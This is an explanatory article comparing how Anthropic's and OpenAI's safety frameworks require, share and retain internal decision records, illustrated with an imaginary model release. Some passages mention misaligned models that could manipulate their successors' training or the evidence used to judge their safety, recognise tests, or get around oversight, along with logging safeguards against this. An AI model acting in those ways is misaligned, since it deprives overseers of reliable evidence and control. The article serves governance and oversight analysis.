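# Internal decision records under frontier AI safety frameworks and who may see them

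## What is an internal decision record?

An internal decision record is a document that shows what an AI developer decided about a potentially dangerous model, who made the decision, and the evidence and reasons behind it. Developers produce these records when they apply their safety frameworks, the published rules they use to assess severe risks from their models and decide whether to go ahead. Some records reach the public in edited form. Others stay inside the company, and access to them varies widely among directors, employees, auditors, regulators and courts.

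### Safety frameworks

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its framework in September 2023. It promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures to keep the risk acceptable, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) restates this promise at the start. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, the promise in practice committed Anthropic to pausing if the safeguards were not ready in time. GovAI adds that company frameworks later served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

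OpenAI's counterpart is its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research. The framework applies only to "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI was preparing another version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

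Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026. In the version that took effect that July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry, and states that it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations alone. It also stopped listing fixed controls for future capability levels. Instead, a developer should make a "strong argument" that the risk is low. This makes internal papers more important, because an inspector can check years later whether listed controls were in place, but needs a written copy of an argument to assess it.

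### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards or further review. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability could open new, unprecedented routes to severe harm and needs safeguards during development as well.

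In biology, a model reaches the High threshold if it gives "novices", people with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. This help is measured against what the same people could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Anthropic has a similar threshold for models that significantly help people with a background such as an undergraduate science degree to make and deploy such weapons.

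No test measures this directly, because nobody can ask volunteers to build a weapon. OpenAI therefore runs automated tests on stand-in tasks and sets in advance an "indicative" score at which a model may have reached the threshold. Its staff can add slower work, such as expert probing or laboratory studies. They treat any one measurement as a lower bound on what users may later get the model to do. They decide whether the model has reached the threshold by "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, so two careful people can disagree about the same scores.

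Two findings from 2026 show how much room this leaves for judgment. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in a forthcoming model, Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on several days of test results and expert assessments. In February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a different threshold, for models able to automate AI research. But Anthropic (2026) conceded that ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

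The wording of a threshold can be as open to dispute as the evidence. Under Anthropic's July 2026 text, one way to reach the threshold for automated research is a doubling in the rate of AI progress that plausibly owes much to automation and seems likely to lead to still faster progress. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, investigated inside Anthropic and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who concluded from that report and Anthropic's policy that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's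 conclusions matched his own and promised a company report on where Anthropic stood against its policy. Anthropic had reworded this threshold in both April and July, so anyone who later wants to understand a finding about it will need to know which wording the assessors applied and how they interpreted it.

### Which decisions a framework governs

Outsiders notice the decision to release a model, but that decision comes late. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research (including training), internal deployment (when employees use the model for practical work), and external deployment. The company requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

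Internal use may not be the least risky of these. According to Anthropic's policy, a model with wide access inside an AI company could have the opportunity to manipulate how its successors are trained, and even the evidence that staff use to judge its safety. Internal use also involves no launch, so it doesn't prompt the publications that normally accompany one. Anthropic commits to discussing some decisions about internal use afterwards in its periodic reports, including whether they still look reasonable, but the internal record may be the only account of many others.

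Frameworks also govern changes to safeguards after a decision, such as tightening a filter that has failed or relaxing one. OpenAI allows itself to adjust its required safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. It may do so only if it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledges the change publicly, and stays more protective than the competitor. That judgement about risk needs a record as much as the original release did.

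### Five kinds of record

An evidence report sets out test results and safeguards and uses them to argue for an estimate of risk. Anthropic's version is the Risk Report, while OpenAI splits the material between a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the case on misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers did not intend) consists of eight numbered claims, followed by a list of limitations. One limitation is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Such admissions are much of an evidence report's value. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and found that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. Anthropic had already disclosed this gap in an internal Capability Report, an earlier form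 of evidence report.

The recommendation comes from people who advise on the decision but don't make the final decision themselves. They may recommend release, more tests, or stronger safeguards. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes the recommendation and explains its reasons. A recommendation commits its signatories to a course of action, even when the evidence report leaves a question open.

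The sign-off is the recorded approval of whoever is entitled to decide. At Anthropic, that is the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; at OpenAI, it is the chief executive or a delegate. Because OpenAI's leadership can reject the advisory group's advice or decide without it, a signature alone does not show whether the group gave advice or whether leadership followed it.

Minutes record who attended a meeting, which papers they had and what they decided. A written dissent is an objection that someone puts on file. Both can preserve disagreement, which tends to disappear from a recommendation once a group has agreed on its wording. Critical comments on a draft may also preserve disagreement. Anthropic solicits such comments on its Risk Reports and sends them to the chief executive with the report.

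A file on suspected non-compliance begins with an allegation that the company has broken its own framework. It should contain the original report, the steps of the investigation, the finding and any correction. Unlike the other papers, it may be about the conduct of the people who made the decision, so it matters who keeps it.

A system card is a document that a developer publishes about a new model, with test results and a description of safeguards. It is not an internal decision record, because the developer writes it for outside readers. The developer can explain why it considers a release acceptable and leave out the options it rejected, the objections it heard and the point at which somebody changed their mind. The two kinds of document can overlap, since Anthropic's Risk Reports share much of their content with its system cards, and OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major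 deployments, in redacted or summarised form if necessary.

### An imaginary release

This case and its numbers are imaginary. A developer has trained a model and wants to sell access to it. Under the developer's framework, a model that could help a novice make a known biological weapon needs special safeguards. The developer uses an automated test of laboratory troubleshooting, on which a score of 70 per cent signals possible danger. The model scores 66 per cent. When the testers let it answer each question eight times and keep the best answer, it scores 72 per cent.

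The testers write an evidence report with both figures and the method behind each. Without it, no one could repeat the test on the next model and compare the results. A later reader might also find only the phrase "below the threshold" in someone's slides, and have no way to learn that the model was above the threshold when tested by a second method.

Two outside biologists read the results. One thinks the model is dangerous because troubleshooting is where novices fail. The other thinks the real barrier is manual skill, which written answers can't supply. The developer could record their disagreement in the meeting minutes or in a dissent by whichever biologist loses the argument. If a laboratory study six months later finds that novices succeed with the model's help, the developer can use this record to see which assumption failed and who doubted it at the time, rather than rely on the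 memory of staff, who may think everybody agreed.

The company's advisory group decides to treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold. It recommends release on three conditions: a filter on dangerous biology questions, no further training of the model by customers, and a new test within 90 days. If this recommendation were lost, the filter might well stay in place, but staff could no longer know why it was there. A product team that hears complaints from legitimate researchers might then loosen the filter, unaware that the approval depended on it.

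The chief executive signs off on the filter and the ban on further training, but extends the deadline for the new test to 180 days because the laboratory is busy. Her sign-off should record the exact version of the model, the date, the change and her reason. Without that record, nobody could establish whether she overruled her advisers deliberately or the longer deadline was a scheduling error. It might also be unclear whether she approved the model that customers received.

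Some weeks after the release, an engineer finds and reports that the filter has been off for one group of customers. The resulting file should show whether this was a technical fault or an exception someone had allowed. If the company repairs the filter and writes nothing down, people will mistake the next such failure for the first.

The developer could publish an accurate system card that reports the 66 per cent score, describes the filter and says the company judged the release acceptable. Its readers would not learn about the 72 per cent figure, the biologist's objection or the extra 90 days. A more candid developer could include these details, but a system card does not inherently have to contain them.

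### Four questions about any record

An internal decision record may exist because a law requires it, because the company promised it in its framework, or only because a careful employee habitually writes things down. OpenAI and Anthropic both keep legal duties partly apart from their voluntary frameworks. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). A promise in a voluntary framework may therefore have no matching duty in the document covering legal requirements.

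An entry that reads "release approved" satisfies a duty to record decisions, but not a duty to record the reasons for them or any objections.

The company may need to keep the record for years. In the imaginary case, the laboratory study arrived after six months, but a lawsuit may take years to begin, and by then the chief executive and both biologists may have left. The starting date also matters, because a retention period that starts at signature can expire while customers are still using the model.

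Some readers have a right to see a document under the law or the company's own governance rules. Others can ask for it, but may receive only a summary or be refused. Others see it only if the company chooses to show them, as when Anthropic invited METR to examine sensitive internal data in 2026. Anthropic redacted much of METR's resulting report before publication, and McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder for others to check. The version of a document that each reader receives therefore matters, as well as whether they receive it.

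## Which records do company safety frameworks require?

Anthropic and OpenAI both promise to document the evidence about a dangerous model before anyone decides what to do with the model, but they promise much less documentation of the decision itself. Anthropic names two people who must approve its Risk Reports but doesn't specify how their approval should be recorded. OpenAI commits to documenting the reasoning of its advisory group, but makes no similar commitment for the chief executive, who can overrule that group. Neither company states how long it will keep these records.

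A company may keep records that its framework doesn't require. Its lawyers may insist on minutes, and careful staff write things down anyway. But the company would not break its framework if it never took those minutes or threw them away after a month.

Other developers, including Meta, also have frameworks. Anthropic's and OpenAI's are useful to compare because OpenAI modeled its evidence reports on Anthropic's, but the two companies then diverged on whose reasons must be written down.

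### From Capability Reports to Risk Reports

Anthropic added Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports to its policy in October 2024. It explained in its change log that putting all the evidence on a model's abilities together would give decision makers a more complete picture of the risk and make it easier for colleagues to give feedback. In the same version, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance, because the most accurate ones changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. It instead required testers to make an affirmative case that a model was still sufficiently far from each threshold.

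OpenAI adopted a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report six months later, and OpenAI acknowledged the parallel with Anthropic in a footnote.

Anthropic's review of its policy's first year, published with the 2024 update, shows how dated records help. Anthropic found that it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, an overrun nobody could have found without dates on file. It had also replaced the placeholder tasks in a test of autonomy without changing the policy, although the old wording arguably required a change. Anthropic considered neither lapse dangerous but concluded that it needed a better process for tracking its compliance.

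Anthropic said it introduced Risk Reports in the February 2026 rewrite of its framework partly to make its decision-making more transparent and accountable. According to GovAI, these reports go beyond a system card by including an overall risk assessment. They also follow a different schedule from system cards. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with each new model, so a launch can easily fall between two reports. Each report covers every model publicly deployed as of a date no more than 30 days before publication.

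Anthropic fills part of this gap with separate analyses of individual models. It must produce one when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed. It must also produce one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or from automated research, than the models it has already analysed. Checking whether Anthropic met that deadline requires knowing the date of the determination, which the policy does not require it to record.

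In a Risk Report, Anthropic must explain how it chose the threats it examined, give the test results for each model and describe the safeguards in place. For each threat, it must assess the risk that remains after those safeguards and discuss whether it believes a model has crossed a threshold. It must also explain whether the benefits justify the risks and, if so, why. This requirement is the closest the policy comes to a duty to record reasons for going ahead.

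The report must cover more if Anthropic concludes that AI developers together are imposing a high level of risk and defends its own decision partly by "marginal risk analysis". This is the argument that Anthropic's systems add relatively little to dangers that other companies' systems create anyway. The report must then compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with competitors' and explain how the comparison affected the conclusion. It must also describe any benefits of continuing and what the company did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

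Regular reports let readers see how an argument changes. In Anthropic's February 2026 report, the first threat was "sabotage", and the case began with expectations based on experience with earlier models and the incentives in training. By August, Anthropic had renamed the threat "misalignment in high-stakes settings" and opened with the claim that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Experience with earlier models now came later, in support of the third claim. A reader would look for the reasons for these changes in drafts and comments, but Anthropic does not promise to keep its drafts.

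### How Anthropic approves a Risk Report

The procedure in section 3.4 of the July 2026 policy begins with Anthropic's own subject-matter experts, who carry out the risk assessments and draft the report. Anthropic does not require them to put their names on the parts they wrote, which could make it hard to find the right person to question later.

Anthropic then seeks comprehensive internal feedback to find weak methods, gaps in the analysis and places that need more evidence. It usually consults trusted outsiders as well. Under the current wording, revised in April 2026, the company may use the internal feedback to improve the report.

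Revising a report in response to reviewers' comments is sensible, but it complicates the record. Suppose a reviewer objects that a test was too easy and the drafters replace it with a harder one. The final report is better, but it no longer shows the original weakness. The reviewer's comment should survive in the feedback sent to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, but the policy doesn't specify whether they receive the original comments or a digest of those still unresolved. A digest would omit this objection because it had been resolved, so a later reader would not learn that the first test was inadequate.

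Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) give final approval both to the risk assessment, which they must find adequate, and to any deployment or development plans that depend on it. A plan can be reckless even if the assessment behind it is thorough, so a useful sign-off would address the two separately. The policy does not specify the form of the approval or require it to record a date, the model version or any conditions. It also does not cover the case where one officer approves and the other refuses.

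After approval, the two officers promptly share their decision, the report and the internal feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic lists the decision separately from the report, so it evidently expects the decision to take a form that people can share. The wording would allow a two-line email, and perhaps a phone call.

If marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's policy requires the board and the Trust to explicitly approve the Risk Report. Their votes would ordinarily leave minutes or written resolutions, though the policy requires neither. The policy also doesn't say who decides whether the role was "major". That decision determines whether the board and the Trust get a vote, and under the policy's wording it could go unrecorded.

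### Anthropic's decisions outside the reports

Many decisions happen between Risk Reports, and the next report must sometimes look back on a decision about internal use. To do that honestly, its writers need to know what their colleagues believed at the time. Anthropic requires this later account but does not require a record when the decision is made, and an account written from memory months later is likely to flatter the people involved. The writers can, however, draw on the review Anthropic carries out before internal deployment, which has its own section in the company's August 2026 report.

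Safeguards also change between reports. Once a Risk Report describes a protection, Anthropic must either maintain it as described or track and report noteworthy deviations, including temporary ones. This should cover a filter that staff switch off for two weeks, but only if someone judges the change noteworthy.

The RSO also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", but the policy doesn't require the RSO to write them down. These decisions could matter as much as any test result, as the November 2026 dispute over the threshold for automated research suggests. A written record would show which interpretation the RSO adopted and whether the RSO had used the same one for the previous model.

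Anthropic is stricter about alleged breaches of its policy. It must promptly investigate reports of potential non-compliance and "document the report and our findings". This duty applies even if the allegation turns out to be false, so dismissed complaints should also leave a record. Someone could then notice years later that several employees had raised the same concern and had it rejected each time. OpenAI makes a looser commitment to "track and appropriately investigate" potential violations, which implies some kind of log but not necessarily written findings.

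Even Anthropic's clause requires documentation only when someone makes a "report". In March 2026 Anthropic published an updated procedure that lets employees make informal inquiries about possible violations. If an employee asks an informal question and accepts the answer, that may not count as a report.

### What OpenAI's advisory group must document

OpenAI first decides whether its framework applies. The framework covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already deals with the risks. This includes every frontier model OpenAI plans to release. It also includes significant agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that substantially advance what such systems can do, even if only employees will use them. An old model can fall under the framework again if OpenAI lets customers train it further.

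The Safety Advisory Group decides ambiguous cases. If staff consider a case obvious and don't consult the group, the framework doesn't require them to record why they excluded a model.

For a covered model, staff compile the results of automated tests in a Capabilities Report, along with any observations that affect how to interpret them. The advisory group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for slower, more thorough research. If safeguards are necessary, staff prepare a Safeguards Report, which must describe each plausible route to severe harm, the protections against it, how well those protections work, the remaining risk and any limitations in the information.

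The group weighs these reports together with the risk that other companies' models already pose. It may recommend deployment, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or different release conditions.

OpenAI's main record-keeping promise is in section 5.1 of its framework, under the heading of internal transparency. The company promises to document "relevant reports made to the SAG" (its Safety Advisory Group), along with the group's decision and reasoning. Appendix B, which contains most of the rules about who decides what, also requires the group to give the company's leadership a rationale with its recommendations.

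OpenAI's clause is a more direct commitment to recording reasons than anything in section 3.4 of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic's reasons have to be in the report, which its experts draft before the decision. OpenAI's clause covers the deliberation after a report, including why the advisers found the evidence convincing.

The clause offers less assurance that disagreement will be recorded. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs, so a divided group can still send leadership a single recommendation. OpenAI could record the chair's decision and reasons, omit the members who disagreed, and still keep its promise. If the group obtains an independent opinion from an outside expert, however, that opinion becomes part of the analysis presented to the group, and so presumably part of the documented reports. In the imaginary release described earlier, the worried biologist's view would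 therefore be better documented if the biologist were an outside consultant rather than a member of the advisory group.

OpenAI also has a fast track for risks of severe harm that develop rapidly. The group can process a report urgently while its chair coordinates an immediate response with leadership. The group's duty to document still applies, but the framework sets no deadline for recording an urgent decision.

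### What OpenAI's leadership must document

OpenAI does not require the chief executive or a delegate to write down reasons for the final decision, which includes accepting any risk that remains after safeguards.

Omitting leadership's reasons does little harm when leadership follows the group's advice, because the group's reasons can explain the decision too. But when leadership departs from the advice, the file must contain the argument against the final decision and need not contain any argument for it. If the imaginary chief executive worked at OpenAI, the record would include her advisers' reasons for wanting a new test within 90 days, but might not include her reason for allowing 180.

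OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, along with any other context about the model that was decisive. This closes some of the gap, because somebody has to know leadership's reasons in order to publish them. But the promise covers only decisions to deploy, not decisions to hold a model back or keep training one. OpenAI did explain in November 2026 that it had held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, but this clause did not require it to.

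A clause requiring a short signed statement of the chief executive's reason would be useful even though emails and messages about the decision probably exist at a large company. Someone searching those messages would have to work out which of several hundred contained the actual reason, and a reason given only in conversation wouldn't be there. A signed statement is also much harder to misread.

### The written justification in OpenAI's second framework

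OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its separate document on legal requirements, sets a stronger duty. The company must document why the risks from a model are acceptable, including reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification "may no longer hold". Recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group and outside experts inform the justification, where they are available and appropriate.

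In the imaginary release, the developer might justify releasing the model on the grounds that a filter blocks dangerous biology questions and that novices lack the manual skill to act on written answers. It could record that this justification would fail if users found a reliable way around the filter or if a laboratory study showed that novices succeed with the model's help. If such a study arrived six months later, nobody would need to argue about whether it was important, because the developer would have decided that before knowing the result.

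OpenAI has to list only conditions that are reasonably foreseeable, and vague ones such as "a material change in risk" would be nearly useless. The framework doesn't specify who must write or sign the justification. OpenAI refers readers to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on who governs deployment.

The two frameworks also cover different risks. OpenAI's newer framework sets a much lower threshold for harm, which is a material contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. It also covers harmful manipulation, such as election interference, which the Preparedness Framework leaves to other policies. A release could therefore need a written justification under the newer framework without raising any issue under the older one. Roughly the reverse is true of models used internally, because the newer framework covers them only in some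 cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight.

OpenAI documents the results of its assessments in a Model Report. For models subject to the EU's AI Act, it must update that report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the basis for accepting the risk. A serious incident or further training that changes the model's abilities could do this. A good list of conditions in the original justification would make this easier to recognise.

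For its most capable models, OpenAI also decides every six months whether an update is necessary. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's Code of Practice. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to record which exception it relied on.

Records of safety incidents are partly optional. When OpenAI investigates an incident, it must determine the root cause, scope and impact. It "may" then hold a retrospective, if needed, to document what it learned.

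OpenAI must record material changes to its framework, and the justifications for them, in a change log and publish both within 30 days. No comparable deadline applies to the justification for a model.

### OpenAI's rewrite of its safety rules

The April 2025 clauses may change, because OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules in August after a July breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI concluded from the breach that it should not rely on isolated test environments alone to contain its most capable systems.

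The order of events makes the Astra decision harder to reconstruct. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical capability. On 1 September 2026, it designated Astra as its first Critical model in cybersecurity. The framework link in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* led to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the April 2025 version. So OpenAI was still applying that version to Astra, without the update it had expected to make first.

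The old text calls for a halt to further development of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, but it does not define that standard. OpenAI addressed the safeguards that Critical capabilities require in its September post. Anyone who later wants to know whether Astra's developers should have stopped, and for how long, will need the internal papers that show when OpenAI settled on those requirements and who approved them.

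By November OpenAI had introduced "safety cases", which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Safety cases put reasons in writing, so they could improve the record considerably. But OpenAI wrote that its determinations at each stage of a model's life "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. Section 5.1 of the April 2025 framework requires OpenAI to document what reaches that group and what the group decides. It does not require OpenAI to keep a safety case for a question that staff settle without the group.

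### Logs of technical changes

Both companies are more specific about recording what happens to their systems than about recording why their leaders approved it. For models with High capability, OpenAI requires a formal process for authorising, documenting, testing and approving every change to its systems before it takes effect. The company must keep comprehensive records of those changes, and more than one person should approve changes to critical infrastructure. OpenAI also lists a database of every action an AI agent takes, which nobody can edit afterwards, as a possible safeguard against misaligned models, but it doesn't propose similar protection for records of the advisory group's reasoning.

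Anthropic has an ambitious goal, which it calls "eyes on everything", for models that reach its threshold for automated research. It would keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by employees or the models themselves, and training that conflicts with the public constitution Anthropic uses to shape its models.

Such logs could help check whether a decision record is accurate. They might show that customers received a different version of the model from the one the chief executive approved, or that an engineer turned off a filter two days before the date in the official account. Establishing why she approved the model would usually require written reasons, because a log can show that a document was open on someone's screen for four minutes but not what that person made of it.

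Cost does not easily explain the imbalance. Constantin reported that OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20 per cent extra computing, while a page of reasons from the chief executive would cost almost nothing. But that page could be embarrassing in a lawsuit, which may better explain why companies are slow to promise one.

### The clauses side by side

The table compares the record-making clauses in Anthropic's July 2026 policy and OpenAI's two frameworks. "Not stated" means the published text has no clause on the point.

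| Developer and framework | Who decides | Record required | Must reasons or dissent be written? | Retention period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy: Risk Reports | Chief executive and RSO; also the board and the Trust if marginal risk plays a major role | Risk Report, accompanied by internal feedback | Reasons: yes, in the report. Dissent: Anthropic seeks critical feedback, but a duty to record dissent from the final decision is not stated | Not stated |
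| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy: suspected non-compliance | RSO receives and addresses reports; staff can choose another recipient | The report and the findings | Findings: yes. Dissent: not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Chief executive or a delegate, on the SAG's recommendation; the board may reverse the decision | Relevant reports to the SAG, and the SAG's decision | SAG's reasons: yes. Leadership's reasons: only through publication, for major deployments. Dissent: not stated | Not stated |
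| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | As in the Preparedness Framework | Written justification and Model Report | Reasons: yes, with conditions under which they may fail. Dissent: not stated | Not stated |

The strongest elements are split between Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic sends criticism of the evidence to the people who decide, so an objection has a fair chance of being kept with the report it concerns. OpenAI requires its advisers' reasons and, under the newer framework, a statement of what would prove the company wrong. A developer could adopt all of these practices without much difficulty, but it would still need to require the final decision maker's reasons, since neither company clearly requires them in every case.

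### How long the papers last

As the last column of the table shows, a company could write a good justification and delete it the following year without violating any of these frameworks.

Both companies make firmer promises about documents that are already public. Anthropic says it will keep past versions of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, available online. It also lists every version of its scaling policy back to September 2023, so anyone can check which rules applied on a given day. It makes no similar promise to keep the internal feedback on a Risk Report, even though outsiders have no copy of that feedback.

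In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had completed an internal report on how new data retention policies could improve its Safeguards. The report concerned protections against misuse, and Anthropic did not present it as a policy for decision records.

Some of Anthropic's other commitments give it practical reasons to keep records for a while. For example, it commissions an outside review of its procedural compliance roughly once a year, and the reviewer would struggle to confirm that the RSO approved a report without a record of the approval. That would justify keeping records until the review ends, but an investigator who arrives in the third year may find them gone. The EU's Code of Practice separately requires its signatories to retain records, even if their voluntary frameworks do not.

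## What may directors and trustees see?

Anthropic sends its directors and trustees the papers behind a Risk Report, but normally only after its executives have approved the report. OpenAI lets a committee of directors demand papers and delay a release, but in its current Preparedness Framework it no longer promises to send papers on its decisions to the board without a request. Delaware law gives directors a broader right to inspect company records than either framework does. Anthropic's trustees are not directors, so their access depends largely on what Anthropic has promised them.

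### Anthropic's board and its Trust

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that this legal form permits directors to consider the public interest but doesn't make them accountable to the public. It therefore created a separate body of five trustees to choose some of the directors.

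The trustees act through a special class of shares. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, these shares let the Trust elect and remove a majority of the board but not dismiss the chief executive directly. A trustee who reads an alarming Risk Report can question the executives. The trustees can also replace directors who fail to act, but have no general power to stop a release themselves.

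Even the trustees' power over the board has limits. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026, before its planned public share sale. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He also thought the Trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If he is right about that, the trustees will need help to judge a technical argument, so it matters whose comments they receive with that argument.

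The board and the Trust may not see everything the executives saw. Under Anthropic's July 2026 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive any available feedback from outside experts before they approve a Risk Report. Afterwards, they must send the board and the Trust the report, their decision and the internal feedback, but they don't have to include the outside feedback. Anthropic may well send it anyway. If it doesn't, a trustee who isn't an AI specialist might miss the comments they would learn most from.

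Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, executives who decided to proceed had to share the decision, the underlying report and both kinds of feedback with the board and the Trust before moving forward. The February 2026 version dropped the requirement to tell the board and the Trust first.

Under the new timing, Risk Reports don't follow the launch schedule, so customers may have been using a model for months by the time directors read the report on it. That is too late for the directors to object to the original release, but the report can still influence what Anthropic does next, such as whether it strengthens a filter or delays a successor.

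As an exception, either the board or the Trust can refuse to approve the report when a decision rests largely on marginal risk analysis. The stricter rule makes sense because every developer can argue at the same time that its own models add little to the danger, and executives under commercial pressure will find that argument attractive.

Suppose the executives in the imaginary release had pointed to a rival's unfiltered model to justify releasing theirs. Under Anthropic's rule, the directors and trustees would see that comparison and could reject it. If the executives had relied only on their filter, they could approve the report themselves, even if the filter was weak. Whether the executives can approve a report themselves therefore depends on the kind of argument they make as well as on how dangerous the model is.

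Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. In October 2026, a Reuters article in The Standard, *Who controls powerful AI?*, named its members as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The July policy doesn't mention this committee. Under the policy, papers go to the board as a whole, so it is unclear whether the committee reads them first or receives anything extra.

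### The Trust's new powers in version 3.2

Anthropic strengthened the Trust's position on 29 April 2026 with version 3.2 of its policy. According to Anthropic's summary, the new version formally requires regular briefings and gives the Trust the power to request external review of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.

The briefings cover plans and developments related to Risk Reports, including model training, tests of dangerous capabilities, safeguards and risk analyses. They could tell trustees about a model while it is still in training, well before anyone writes a report on it. This partly makes up for the loss of advance notice. But "regularly" could mean monthly or twice a year, and the policy doesn't require written papers or minutes. A trustee who later believes the executives played down a test result may have only her own notes to rely on.

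The Trust's power to request a review is firmer. If it asks for an external review of a Risk Report, or of particular sections, Anthropic must conduct one. Without such a request, Anthropic must complete a full review only when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and redactions prevent readers of the public version from judging the conclusions. The Trust can also ask for a private review, which might suit a trustee who wants a candid second opinion on a sensitive biological test.

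The Trust or the board can also help trigger the mandatory review. A report counts as "significantly redacted" if any one of the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust judges that it is. So if the other condition for a review is met, the executives can't avoid one by insisting that their redactions are harmless.

Anthropic must obtain the Trust's approval of the reviewers but need only consult the board. This is one of the few places where the Trust has more say than the directors it elects. Without this power, executives who disliked a request for a review could choose a sympathetic reviewer. (The next section but one explains how the reviews work.)

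The timing of external review somewhat weakens the power. Anthropic shares a report with external reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Trustees may therefore finish reading the report, or vote in the exceptional case, before the reviewers reply. Anthropic says it will try to move towards completing the review first, and may later require this.

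### Who hears about suspected breaches

Anthropic treats its directors and trustees differently when someone alleges that the company has broken its policy. It must update the board every quarter on reports of potential non-compliance, confirmed or not, and promptly notify the board of any confirmed report that involves a material safety risk. If an allegation concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one person who receives it must be a director.

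None of these clauses mentions the Trust. Anthropic could raise the same matters in its briefings, and directors could pass them on, but no clause entitles trustees to the quarterly update. The omission is odd because the Trust's main power is to choose directors. Trustees deciding whether to keep a director would want to know how the board had handled complaints, and a director who handled them badly has little reason to tell them.

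Including unconfirmed reports helps the board. If executives passed on only the complaints they had upheld, they could keep a serious allegation from directors by rejecting it. With the full list, a director can ask why four similar complaints were all rejected. However, the policy requires "updates", and an update might be a table with one line per complaint, so the director may have to ask for the underlying file.

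### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 and made it an independent board committee that September. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) named four members: Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair; Adam D'Angelo, the head of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

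The post said company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. The committee would also receive regular reports on technical assessments of current and future models, and on monitoring after release. It would meet regularly with staff from the safety and security teams, which gives those staff a chance to tell directors what their managers have left out. Together with the full board, the committee could delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns. OpenAI (2025) restated this power in an update for the February AI summit in Paris.

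The committee can delay a release only if it hears about it in time. Briefings on "major model releases" would presumably come before the release, but OpenAI set no minimum notice. It also didn't define "major", so an internal deployment, or a decision to let customers train an older model further, might not qualify.

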